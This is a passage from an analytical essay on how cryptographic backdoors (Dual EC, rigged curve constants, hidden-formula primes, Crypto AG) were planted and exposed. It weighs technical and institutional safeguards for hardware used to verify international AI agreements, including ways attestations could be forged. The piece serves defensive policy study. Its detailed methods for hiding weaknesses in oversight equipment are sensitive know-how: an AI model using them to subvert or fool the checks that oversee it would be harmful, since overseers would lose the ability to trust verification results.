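Publication alone didn't stop Dual EC, which stayed in NIST's standard for years after outsiders had explained the attack. Unlike AES, Dual EC didn't have to win a competition. NIST approved four generators together, so nobody had to argue that the slowest one, with its unexplained constant, was the best.

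For AI verification equipment, Harack and colleagues suggest open development with cash prizes, growing with each version, for the first person to report a flaw. They think this could produce tougher testing than even the great powers could manage alone. The equipment's design can be public while the test questions stay secret. Prizes would have done little about Dual EC, though, because the problem there wasn't finding the flaw.

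### Published design reasons

DES relies on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM designed them with some help from the NSA, and neither explained how they had chosen the entries. Many outsiders suspected a back door.

The tables in DES protected it against differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA knew about before Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. This attack tracks how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form, and randomly filled tables would have made DES far weaker against it. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM published the design rules for the tables and explained that the designers had kept the rules secret to avoid revealing the attack. One rule is that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits, and anyone can check that the tables follow it.

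The suspicion about the tables was therefore wrong, and the real weakness was the 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA had helped protect DES against a clever attack but left it open to anyone with enough computing power, which very few organisations besides the NSA had in the 1970s.

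For two decades, outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy about the S-boxes was honest. Publishing the reasons for their design would have settled the question. GEA-1's designers would have struggled to meet the same requirement, because they would have had to explain feedback rules that random choice almost never produces. In AI verification, this safeguard would require designers to give a checkable reason for every table and constant in the equipment. However, a good reason may fit many constants, and a dishonest designer can pick among them.

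### Verifiable constants

Verifiable constants limit a designer's freedom to choose values. Deriving Q from the hash of a public phrase would have closed the back door in Dual EC, even if the designer had secretly tried a million phrases and picked the most convenient one.

The reason is that finding the multiplier for any one of a million random points is no easier than finding it for a single given point. Someone with a method that always solved one point in a batch of a million could use it to solve a particular point X, by building the batch from X plus each of a million different known multiples of P. If the method found that X + 5P = 12P, for example, they would know that X = 7P. The batch method would therefore also solve the single-point problem, and no practical way to do that is publicly known for P-256.

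Trying many phrases does help a designer looking for a constant that happens to be weak. An elliptic curve has constants of its own, such as the two 2s in *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. Suppose an agency secretly knows how to break one curve in a million. It can keep adjusting an innocent-looking procedure until one version produces a breakable curve, and publish only that version.

*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), written as mock advice to a saboteur, measures how much room there is to manipulate a curve's constants. The easiest procedure to exploit starts from an arbitrary seed and hashes it to get the constants. Many standards call such curves "verifiably random", but the BADA55 Research Team points out that the check only confirms that someone hashed the seed correctly. The team produced about 2^50 curves this way, roughly a thousand trillion, in two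 days on 41 graphics cards.

A stricter procedure takes its seed from a familiar number such as π. The BADA55 Research Team's *BADA55 Crypto* (2015) presents a curve based on the cosine of 1, with a plausible reason for every step. When Johannes Merkle objected that cos(1) was arbitrary and that π and *e* were much more prominent, the team produced a second curve from *e*. One constant in each curve contains the digits BADA55, or "badass", when written in hexadecimal (base 16). The team puts the odds of this at about one in 130,000.

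The BADA55 demonstration generated about a million curves and selected the desired ones. It used only 34 starting points, which were 17 familiar numbers and their reciprocals. Other choices, such as the hash function and how to derive the second constant from the first, multiplied the possibilities by about 30,000. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, considers the freedom in these other choices the main point of the demonstration.

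The digits are harmless and stand in for a secret weakness. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a saboteur could have targeted a weakness found in one curve in a million by trying plausible variations on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a widely used set from 2005. For a Microsoft procedure, the estimate is one in a hundred thousand. The researchers don't claim that anyone did this, and nobody has published a weakness of this kind in the curves that pass the usual security checks.

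### A prime with a hidden formula

In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) built a back door into a prime number. The security of older forms of key exchange and digital signature depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime. The best method for computing them runs much faster if the prime comes from a suitable formula and the attacker knows that formula.

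Here is a tiny example. Take the formula *x*² + *x* + 3 and the fraction 4/7. Put the fraction into the formula and multiply the result by 7² to get a whole number:

4² + 4 × 7 + 3 × 7² = 16 + 28 + 147 = 191.

This is a prime, and nothing about 191 points to the formula or the fraction.

The researchers used a longer formula and a fraction made of two 51-digit numbers to create a 309-digit (1,024-bit) prime. An outsider would have to search about 2^80 formulas to uncover the trick. Creating the prime took one processor core 12 hours. With the formula, the main computation for breaking it took a little over two months on an academic cluster, and each individual problem then took 80 minutes. Estimates at the time suggested that breaking an ordinary prime of that size would require special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

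Fried and colleagues found only one defence for users, which is to demand primes from a verifiable procedure. A prime produced by hashing a seed has practically no chance of fitting such a formula, however many seeds the designer tries. The US standard for digital signatures already recommended publishing the seed, but this was optional and few people did it, just as hardly anyone used Dual EC's alternative points. In 2016 more than 900,000 web servers used primes from a set published without seeds. The researchers found no rigged primes in wide use, but they would not have detected a well-hidden one.

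Some AI verification schemes couldn't generate their constants by hashing a phrase. The proof system described earlier uses the constants G, *t*G, *t*²G and so on, and somebody has to use the secret *t* to calculate them. A regulator who wants verifiable constants would need one of the newer proof systems that have no such secret.

### Randomness chosen after delivery

A designer can't steer a procedure whose random input doesn't exist yet. One proposal, the Million Dollar Curve, therefore takes its seed from lottery results. A post in the mailing-list thread *Million Dollar Curve* objects that people have rigged lotteries before, and that an attacker who controlled just the last draws could choose among an enormous number of curves.

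Rival states could generate the random number themselves. Each would first publish the hash of a secret number, so that neither could change its number after seeing the other's. They would then reveal the numbers and add them. A state that disliked the likely result could refuse to reveal its number, but everyone would see the refusal.

Late randomness can also repair a rigged program. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers a hash function that works properly unless the input begins with a secret string. It then returns the rest of the input, so the saboteur can make it produce any output. In an AI check, a similar trick could give an unapproved program the fingerprint of an approved one. Ordinary testing would almost never find the secret string.

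The researchers' remedy is to pick a list of public random numbers after the supplier has delivered the function. The user combines the input with each number in turn, hashes each result, adds the hashes together and hashes the sum. One random number would not be enough, because the saboteur could read it and choose an input that still triggered the fault. With a long enough list, the saboteur can't corrupt every part of the sum at once, and the researchers proved that the repaired function behaves like a sound one. The proof assumes that the function is wrong on only a tiny share of inputs and that honest code does the combining.

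### Reproducible builds and public logs

A sound design gives no protection if the shipped product doesn't match it. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that a device runs. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so outsiders can rebuild a release and compare it with the one the maker shipped.

A public log records the fingerprint of every release. Each entry depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old entry without being detected. A customer's device can refuse any software that isn't in the log. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests on its own servers. The operator could still show different logs to different customers, so customers or their devices need to compare the logs they receive.

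Rebuilding Juniper's software from the engineers' own copy would have exposed the intruders' change to Q if they altered only a copy on the server that prepared new releases, because the rebuilt file would have differed from the shipped one. If they altered the master copy, the two files would have matched, and someone would have had to notice the change itself. That should have been easy, since there was no reason to change Q between releases and a simple automatic comparison could have flagged it. But neither a rebuild nor a log would have revealed the 2008 fault, because the fault was in the source code and the shipped program matched it.

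A log would also have been awkward for Crypto AG, which sold different ciphers in the same casing. The company would have had to list every version publicly or explain to some customers why theirs was missing.

The compiler is another possible point of attack. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to certain programs, including new versions of itself. Two people who use the same rigged compiler will get matching files, so it helps to rebuild with compilers of different origins.

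For AI oversight, both sides would need to be able to rebuild the approved program from source code they had read. The fingerprint in an attestation would also need to cover the program's startup settings and the software built into the chip.

### Combining independent components

Suppose a regulator accepts a result only if devices from three suppliers confirm it, and each supplier has a 20% chance of being subverted. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are subverted is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If one hidden owner controls all three, that chance is 20%, and the extra devices add no protection.

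Extra devices can also make leaks more likely. If every device sees the laboratory's secrets, a single subverted one can leak them. With three independent suppliers, each with a 20% chance of supplying a subverted device, the chance of at least one subverted device is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

| Arrangement | Chance that a false result can pass | Chance that secrets can leak |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 20% | 20% |
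| Three devices, independent suppliers | 0.8% | 49% |
| Three devices, one hidden owner | 20% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance that the suppliers share a hidden owner raises the chance that a false result can pass to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 2.7%, more than three times the figure for independent suppliers. Egypt faced this problem when it left Crypto AG for another firm under Western influence.

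Cankaya tries to get the benefit of several suppliers without the leaks. Simple devices from different supply chains would calculate the same fingerprints and check one another. The laboratory would receive a copy of everything they sent out and recalculate it. It would also pass the signals through its own equipment to change their timing, so that a device couldn't hide information in its pauses. A device could then leak secrets only through an output the laboratory could predict exactly.

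Random-number generators are easier to combine. If a program adds the outputs of two generators bit by bit, the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is sound and the other can't react to its output. RSA's customers would have been much safer if BSAFE had mixed Dual EC with an independent generator. But this protection works only if the second generator runs, and Juniper's never did. A useful test would switch off each component in turn and confirm that the system stops.

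### The dispute over hybrid key exchange

Internet engineers have argued for more than a year about this kind of combination. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has standardised a replacement for key exchange called ML-KEM. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A hybrid exchange runs an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM together and mixes the two results into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. A pure exchange uses ML-KEM alone.

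The argument is over a document that describes how to use pure ML-KEM in TLS. Opponents accuse the NSA of seeking approval for weaker encryption, as they believe it did with Dual EC. Lee (2026) says in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. Dukhovni (2026), replying in the same thread, points out that the document is informational and marks the pure option as not recommended. In his view, it only gives a stable specification to people who have already chosen that option.

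In *WG Last Call*, Blumenthal (2026) supports allowing pure ML-KEM, reasoning that post-quantum encryption is meant to protect data with long-term value. If a quantum computer eventually breaks the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid scheme, the secrecy of old recordings will depend on ML-KEM with or without the hybrid. But if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that works on ordinary computers before quantum computers arrive, only the elliptic-curve half will protect the data.

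A working group consultation that ended in November 2025 produced no consensus to publish the document as it stood, according to the group's summary, also titled *WG Last Call*. After two more rounds and several appeals, the IETF opened a wider consultation on 30 July 2026, with comments due by 13 August, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026).

Both halves of the hybrid then came under suspicion within a few days. On 30 November Anthropic published research on attacking lattice problems. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) explains that the speed-up appears only on problems much larger than those in ML-KEM, so it isn't a practical break. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) notes that officials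 have named no algorithms, though several specialists suspect 256-bit elliptic curves. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian thinks that statement referred only to the published lattice research.

These events strengthen the case for hybrids, because few people could have predicted which half would come into doubt first. If the specialists are right, a hybrid that uses such a curve may now be little stronger than pure ML-KEM. Its users could restore a second layer of protection by adding a post-quantum method based on different mathematics.

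Whatever the NSA's motives, buyers are in a better position than they were with Dual EC. ML-KEM came out of an open competition, and everyone can see what pure ML-KEM leaves out compared with the hybrid. Federal agencies can also buy the hybrid, which is safer. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST has confirmed a way to validate products with hybrid key exchange, whereas a product with safer Dual EC points could not pass validation.

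AI chips could use the same approach for attestation. Each chip would sign its reports twice. The two signatures would use methods based on different mathematics, and two separate organisations would certify the keys. An attacker would then need to forge both signatures.

### Taking devices apart at random

Inspectors can compare two software files bit by bit, but they can't prove that two advanced chips are identical. Researchers in nuclear arms control have faced a similar problem with the instruments that inspectors would use to examine warheads. One remedy is to build many copies of the instrument and let the suspicious side choose at random which to use and which to take apart in its own laboratory. The supplier doesn't know which copies will be taken apart, so the other side could discover any copy it rigs.

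Suppose someone has rigged 10% of a large stock. Each randomly chosen device then has a 90% chance of being sound, and the chance that 29 of them are all sound is 0.9^29, or about 5%. The number needed rises quickly as the rigged share falls:

| Rigged devices | Devices to take apart for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% of a large stock | 29 |
| 1% of a large stock | 299 |
| 0.1% of a large stock | 2,995 |
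| A single device in a stock of 10,000 | 9,500 |

Harack and colleagues therefore think this method works best when a cheater has to alter many devices. A laboratory trying to hide a tenth of its computing would probably have to alter that many. But a spy might need only one rigged device inside a sealed group of chips to read the unencrypted data there, and inspectors would have to destroy nearly the whole stock to be confident of finding it.

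The equipment would have to be cheap and easy to replace. Cankaya suggests designing the optical parts so that inspectors can remove them at short notice and take them to a lab. Chips are harder to examine, but according to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can reliably photograph the circuits of older chips that have a single layer and much larger features. Such chips would be too slow to run advanced AI but could handle simple checks.

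Inspecting randomly selected devices can reveal only those that differ from their intended design. The H-460s that Crypto AG sold with an NSA cipher were built as intended, so a customer could have dismantled its whole stock without finding one that differed from the others. Similarly, if the approved design of an AI chip contained a back door, inspectors could take apart thousands of chips and find that they all matched the design.

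## Institutional safeguards tested against the cases

Dismantling a chip can show that it matches its approved design, but someone still has to decide whether the design should be approved. NIST approved Dual EC after experts had figured out how a back door in it would work. Institutional safeguards try to improve such decisions by changing who makes them, what those people can find out, and who is free to object.

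### Separating standard-setters from intelligence agencies

After the Snowden reports, NIST asked outside experts to review how it writes cryptographic standards. In their July 2014 report, they urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. They didn't tell NIST to stop working with the NSA, but they suggested seeking changes to any legal duty to work with the agency that kept NIST from producing the best standards.

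NIST's new rules, issued in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977, commit it to publish drafts for comment and to be open about the NSA's part in its work. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA and several other agencies, partly so that civilian standards fit with those for classified systems. The law doesn't require NIST to agree with the NSA.

Of these reforms, hiring would probably have done the most against Dual EC. A specialist in elliptic curves on NIST's own staff could have told Kelsey what Johnson's email about Q meant. *A letter from US security researchers* on Matthew Green's blog points out that the NSA's push for the algorithm began at ANSI. Stricter separation at NIST would therefore have come too late, and an agency that can't work through one standards body can try another.

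It is hard to tell how open NIST has become. In August 2022 Daniel Bernstein, one of the researchers who reconstructed Dual EC's history, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over post-quantum standards. Events in December 2026 exposed a different weakness. After AI companies reported flaws in cryptography now in use, Soghoian observed that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been the most useful source of technical information. NIST posted one short statement late on 3 December and didn't link to it from its home page or news pages. A formally independent standards body can still depend on an intelligence agency for technical information, though that doesn't mean the NSA controls NIST.

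A body that sets standards for AI verification would want advice from such agencies too, since they know a lot about attacks and, in the case of DES's tables, helped to prevent one. It could require written advice, publish who gave it, and refuse any constant that its own staff couldn't explain.

### Disclosing owners and funders

The beneficial owner of a company is the person or organisation that ultimately controls it, whatever name appears on its papers. Crypto AG's bearer shares kept its beneficial owner's name out of every register. Since 2019, Switzerland has generally allowed companies to keep such shares only if they are listed on a stock exchange or lodge the shares with a custodian.

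A register of beneficial owners would have given the Swiss police someone to question in 1994 and perhaps a false declaration to prosecute, but it might not have led them to the CIA. The Munich trustee firm didn't know that the Americans held half the shares, and Siemens had agreed to pose as the owner, so the register could have contained a false but plausible entry naming Siemens. Disclosure rules work best when the owners don't have a government helping them hide.

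Customers may not be able to read the ownership register anyway. In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened these registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

None of this would have helped RSA Security's customers, because the secret in that case was a payment. Reuters' sources said the NSA had paid RSA to make Dual EC the default. If they are right, customers would have learned of the payment under a rule requiring companies to disclose money received for a technical choice. The public warning of 2007 would then have given them a pressing reason to switch. Even so, people can overlook a funder who is openly named. The Extended Random proposal identified one of its authors as an NSA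 employee, and RSA still built it into BSAFE.

Juniper won't name the customer that asked for Dual EC. To prevent similar secrecy, a rule could require suppliers of AI verification equipment to declare, under penalty, their owners, their funders and anyone who asked for a particular algorithm, constant or default setting. An intelligence service might still persuade a supplier to lie, but its staff would then know the supplier was breaking the rules.

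### Overseers with their own access

For 26 years, Swiss intelligence told none of its several overseers about Crypto AG. In its reply to the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, the Swiss government confirmed that the delegation first heard of the operation from the defence minister in November 2019. The service also didn't disclose it at its monthly meetings with the minister, although these regularly covered operations and were minuted from January 2014.

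The government blamed the officials who hid the operation, not the controls. But if the officials were at fault, that is a reason to want controls that work without their cooperation. Switzerland already had one in unannounced inspections, which keep officials from choosing in advance what to show. Its independent supervisor of intelligence activities, a separate body from the GPDel, inspected the service's archive rooms this way during the affair.

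Surprise visits help little if the inspectors don't recognise what they find. The GPDel read about the two grades of encryption in 1994 and did not follow it up. An overseer of AI would need its own engineers, able to take source code, build records and logs directly from the systems that hold them and to question staff without a manager present. Evaluators working inside a laboratory come close to this if they decide which files to open, rather than the laboratory.

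Overseers can also keep secrets from one another. The GPDel turned down a plan for the independent supervisor to examine whether the service's work with the army's electronic operations centre was lawful. It also offered Oberholzer's secret report only to the defence minister. The rest of the government rejected that arrangement, so the government's official reply covers only the GPDel's public findings. The secret report may have contained good reasons for caution, but the ministers responded to conclusions without seeing all the evidence for them.

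### Protecting insiders who report weaknesses

Crypto AG fired Frutiger for repairing ciphers. It dismissed Bühler, sued him and made him agree to a penalty for every conversation with the press. The US government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Given these consequences, most of their colleagues understandably kept quiet.

Protection from dismissal would have solved only part of the problem. The insider went to the Swiss police in 1977, but they couldn't test his claim, and the intelligence service later kept the answer secret. An insider also needs a channel to people who can test the claim and who gain nothing from the weakness.

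Legal protection for whistleblowers has developed slowly. In March 2020, less than a month after the Crypto AG story broke, the Swiss parliament definitively rejected a bill on whistleblowers in private companies. The United States extended protection to intelligence contractors in 2018, five years after the disclosures by Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor. That law covers reports to inspectors general and congressional committees, but not to newspapers.

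California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain employees of large AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer at a chip company who learned that someone had copied the signing key. An oversight agreement would have to protect people at every supplier, including contractors, and cancel any private settlement that stops them from talking to the overseer.

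Many insiders will have no documents. An anonymous commenter on a post by Schneier wrote that in the 1990s the NSA asked him once, and its Canadian counterpart twice, to weaken the random-number generator in his company's products so that the keys would be easy to search. In return, he wrote, he would have had no trouble getting export licences. He says he refused, and that each conversation was one-to-one, with nothing in writing. Nobody can check his account, which proves nothing on its own. But a confidential office that received similar accounts from several companies could compare names, dates and methods, which blog readers cannot do.

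### Rules on keeping or seeking a weakness

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw they have found or keep it secret for their own use. The NSA and the CIA take part, as do departments with an interest in getting flaws fixed, such as Commerce and Homeland Security. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

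Few figures on the VEP's results are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the agencies had reconsidered. It lists the number of disclosed flaws that manufacturers have since repaired as "unknown". It also omits how many flaws the agencies kept secret, so readers can't tell whether they disclosed most of the flaws or only a few.

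Congress's intelligence committees get more numbers in a classified report. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that these include the number of flaws that agencies discovered but excluded from review through loopholes in the process.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would probably have stopped neither Crypto AG nor Dual EC. It covers flaws that agencies discover, not ones they plant. Its charter, which the White House published in 2017, also allows exceptions for agreements with foreign partners, and Crypto AG depended on such an agreement. Soghoian adds that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

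The NSA has separate rules on seeking back doors, including the warning requirement that Reuters reported in 2020. According to Reuters, the agency wrote the rules after the Snowden leaks to make exposure and compromise less likely. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity branch, declined to describe them, saying, "We don't share specific processes and procedures."

The warning rule has some promise, since comparing Juniper's releases could have exposed the intruders' change in 2012. But an agency would reveal its interest in the product by giving a warning, and the same agency would decide whether the danger to customers justified doing so. As far as the public knows, nobody represents the customers in that decision.

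An AI agreement could have a simpler rule, because its equipment exists only to be trusted. The parties could promise never to seek hidden access to the equipment and to report any flaw they found within a fixed number of days. No inspector could confirm that an intelligence agency was keeping this promise, but the promise would turn a secret policy choice into a breach that an insider could report.

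AI is also increasing the number of flaws to review under the VEP. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming surge. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

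### The disclosure of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so the company could release the details.

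Outsiders could then check the results. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this was very easy for HAWK, because the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version and anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. A small improvement in a theoretical attack is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

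The companies handled their next findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

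The case for this caution is strong. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a published method would let attackers start at once. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the problem is, expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems.

But the public had to take every important claim on trust. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. On the same day, it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also told operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts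 struggling to work out how serious the danger was.

Secrecy didn't keep people from guessing. Filippo Valsorda inferred what he could about 256-bit elliptic curves from the list of methods in the NSA's own guidance. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian believes the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access if they spoke. These restrictions fall on the people best able to correct a false official statement.

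The choice of whom to tell first also matters. A government that learns of a weakness before everyone else can warn its own networks, but it can also read other people's messages until they protect themselves too. There is no evidence that any US agency has done this with the new findings, though outsiders could not detect it. They also cannot tell whether the NSA already knew. Soghoian argues that if it did, its silence deprived the world of years in which to replace the old methods in an orderly way.

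Some checking is possible without publishing an attack:

- The companies could publish a hash of their full findings now and the findings themselves later. Everyone could then confirm what they had known on that date.
- Outsiders could derive a public key from a familiar phrase, so that nobody knew its private key, and ask for the private key. A correct answer would prove that the attack works without showing how.
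- Cryptographers from several countries could examine the method in confidence, with the right to publish their verdict on how serious it is.

The challenge works only if the attack is practical, and it would confirm to attackers which method to study. The panel would be better for a theoretical weakness. Using it would mean trusting new people, but they wouldn't all answer to the government that advised on what to disclose.

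Under an international AI agreement, the order in which parties are told about a security flaw would be more contentious. Suppose an American company discovers how to forge attestations from the chips that the United States and China use to check on each other. If it tells Washington first, the United States can cheat until China finds out. The agreement would therefore need to require anyone who finds such a flaw to notify all parties at the same time, and to bar everyone from relying on the affected attestations until the flaw is fixed.

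### Control by several rival states

Widman hoped that the CIA and the BND would keep each other honest, but both owners wanted the machines to be weak. Adding partners doesn't help users if every partner benefits from reading their messages. Maximator had five members, and none of them warned Crypto AG's customers.

A wider membership is a safeguard only if the members look closely. ISO's national delegations accepted the American text with Dual EC in it, but they were more careful after the Snowden leaks. When the NSA proposed two ciphers called Simon and Speck, experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted, partly because they distrusted the agency and wanted a fuller explanation of the designs. In 2018 ISO declined to add the ciphers to its standard for small devices. Nobody had found a back door in them, so the delegates may have rejected sound designs. But they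 had the expertise to ask questions and enough votes to refuse, and their own countries would have had to use the resulting standard. The protection was incomplete, because another ISO group standardised both ciphers for radio tags the same year.

In a joint US–Chinese scheme for checking AI, the same two partners would have strong reasons to prevent some kinds of subversion and little reason to prevent others:

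| What could go wrong | Who loses | Would a partner object? |
|---|---|---|
| One state's secrets leak to the other | The first state | Yes |
| One state passes the checks by cheating | The other state | Yes |
| A third country's secrets leak to both | The third country | Probably not |
| A state uses the system to read its own citizens' messages | The citizens | Only if it also threatened the other state |

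Rivalry between the partners protects users only if a breach of the users' secrets would also hurt one of the partners, and that partner can detect the breach and stop the system. The BND could detect the breach but couldn't stop the system, since its objections didn't keep NATO allies off the NSA's list of targets.

Third countries could be better protected with a seat on the governing body, their own inspectors, and a vote on any change to what the system looks for. Citizens are harder to represent, because their own government may be the one that wants to read their messages. Publishing the software and each change to it would help somewhat, since independent experts could see whether a tool for finding weapons research had started to search for something else. A court or regulator that neither intelligence service controls would also need the power to stop such a change, but some of the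 states that matter most have no such institution.
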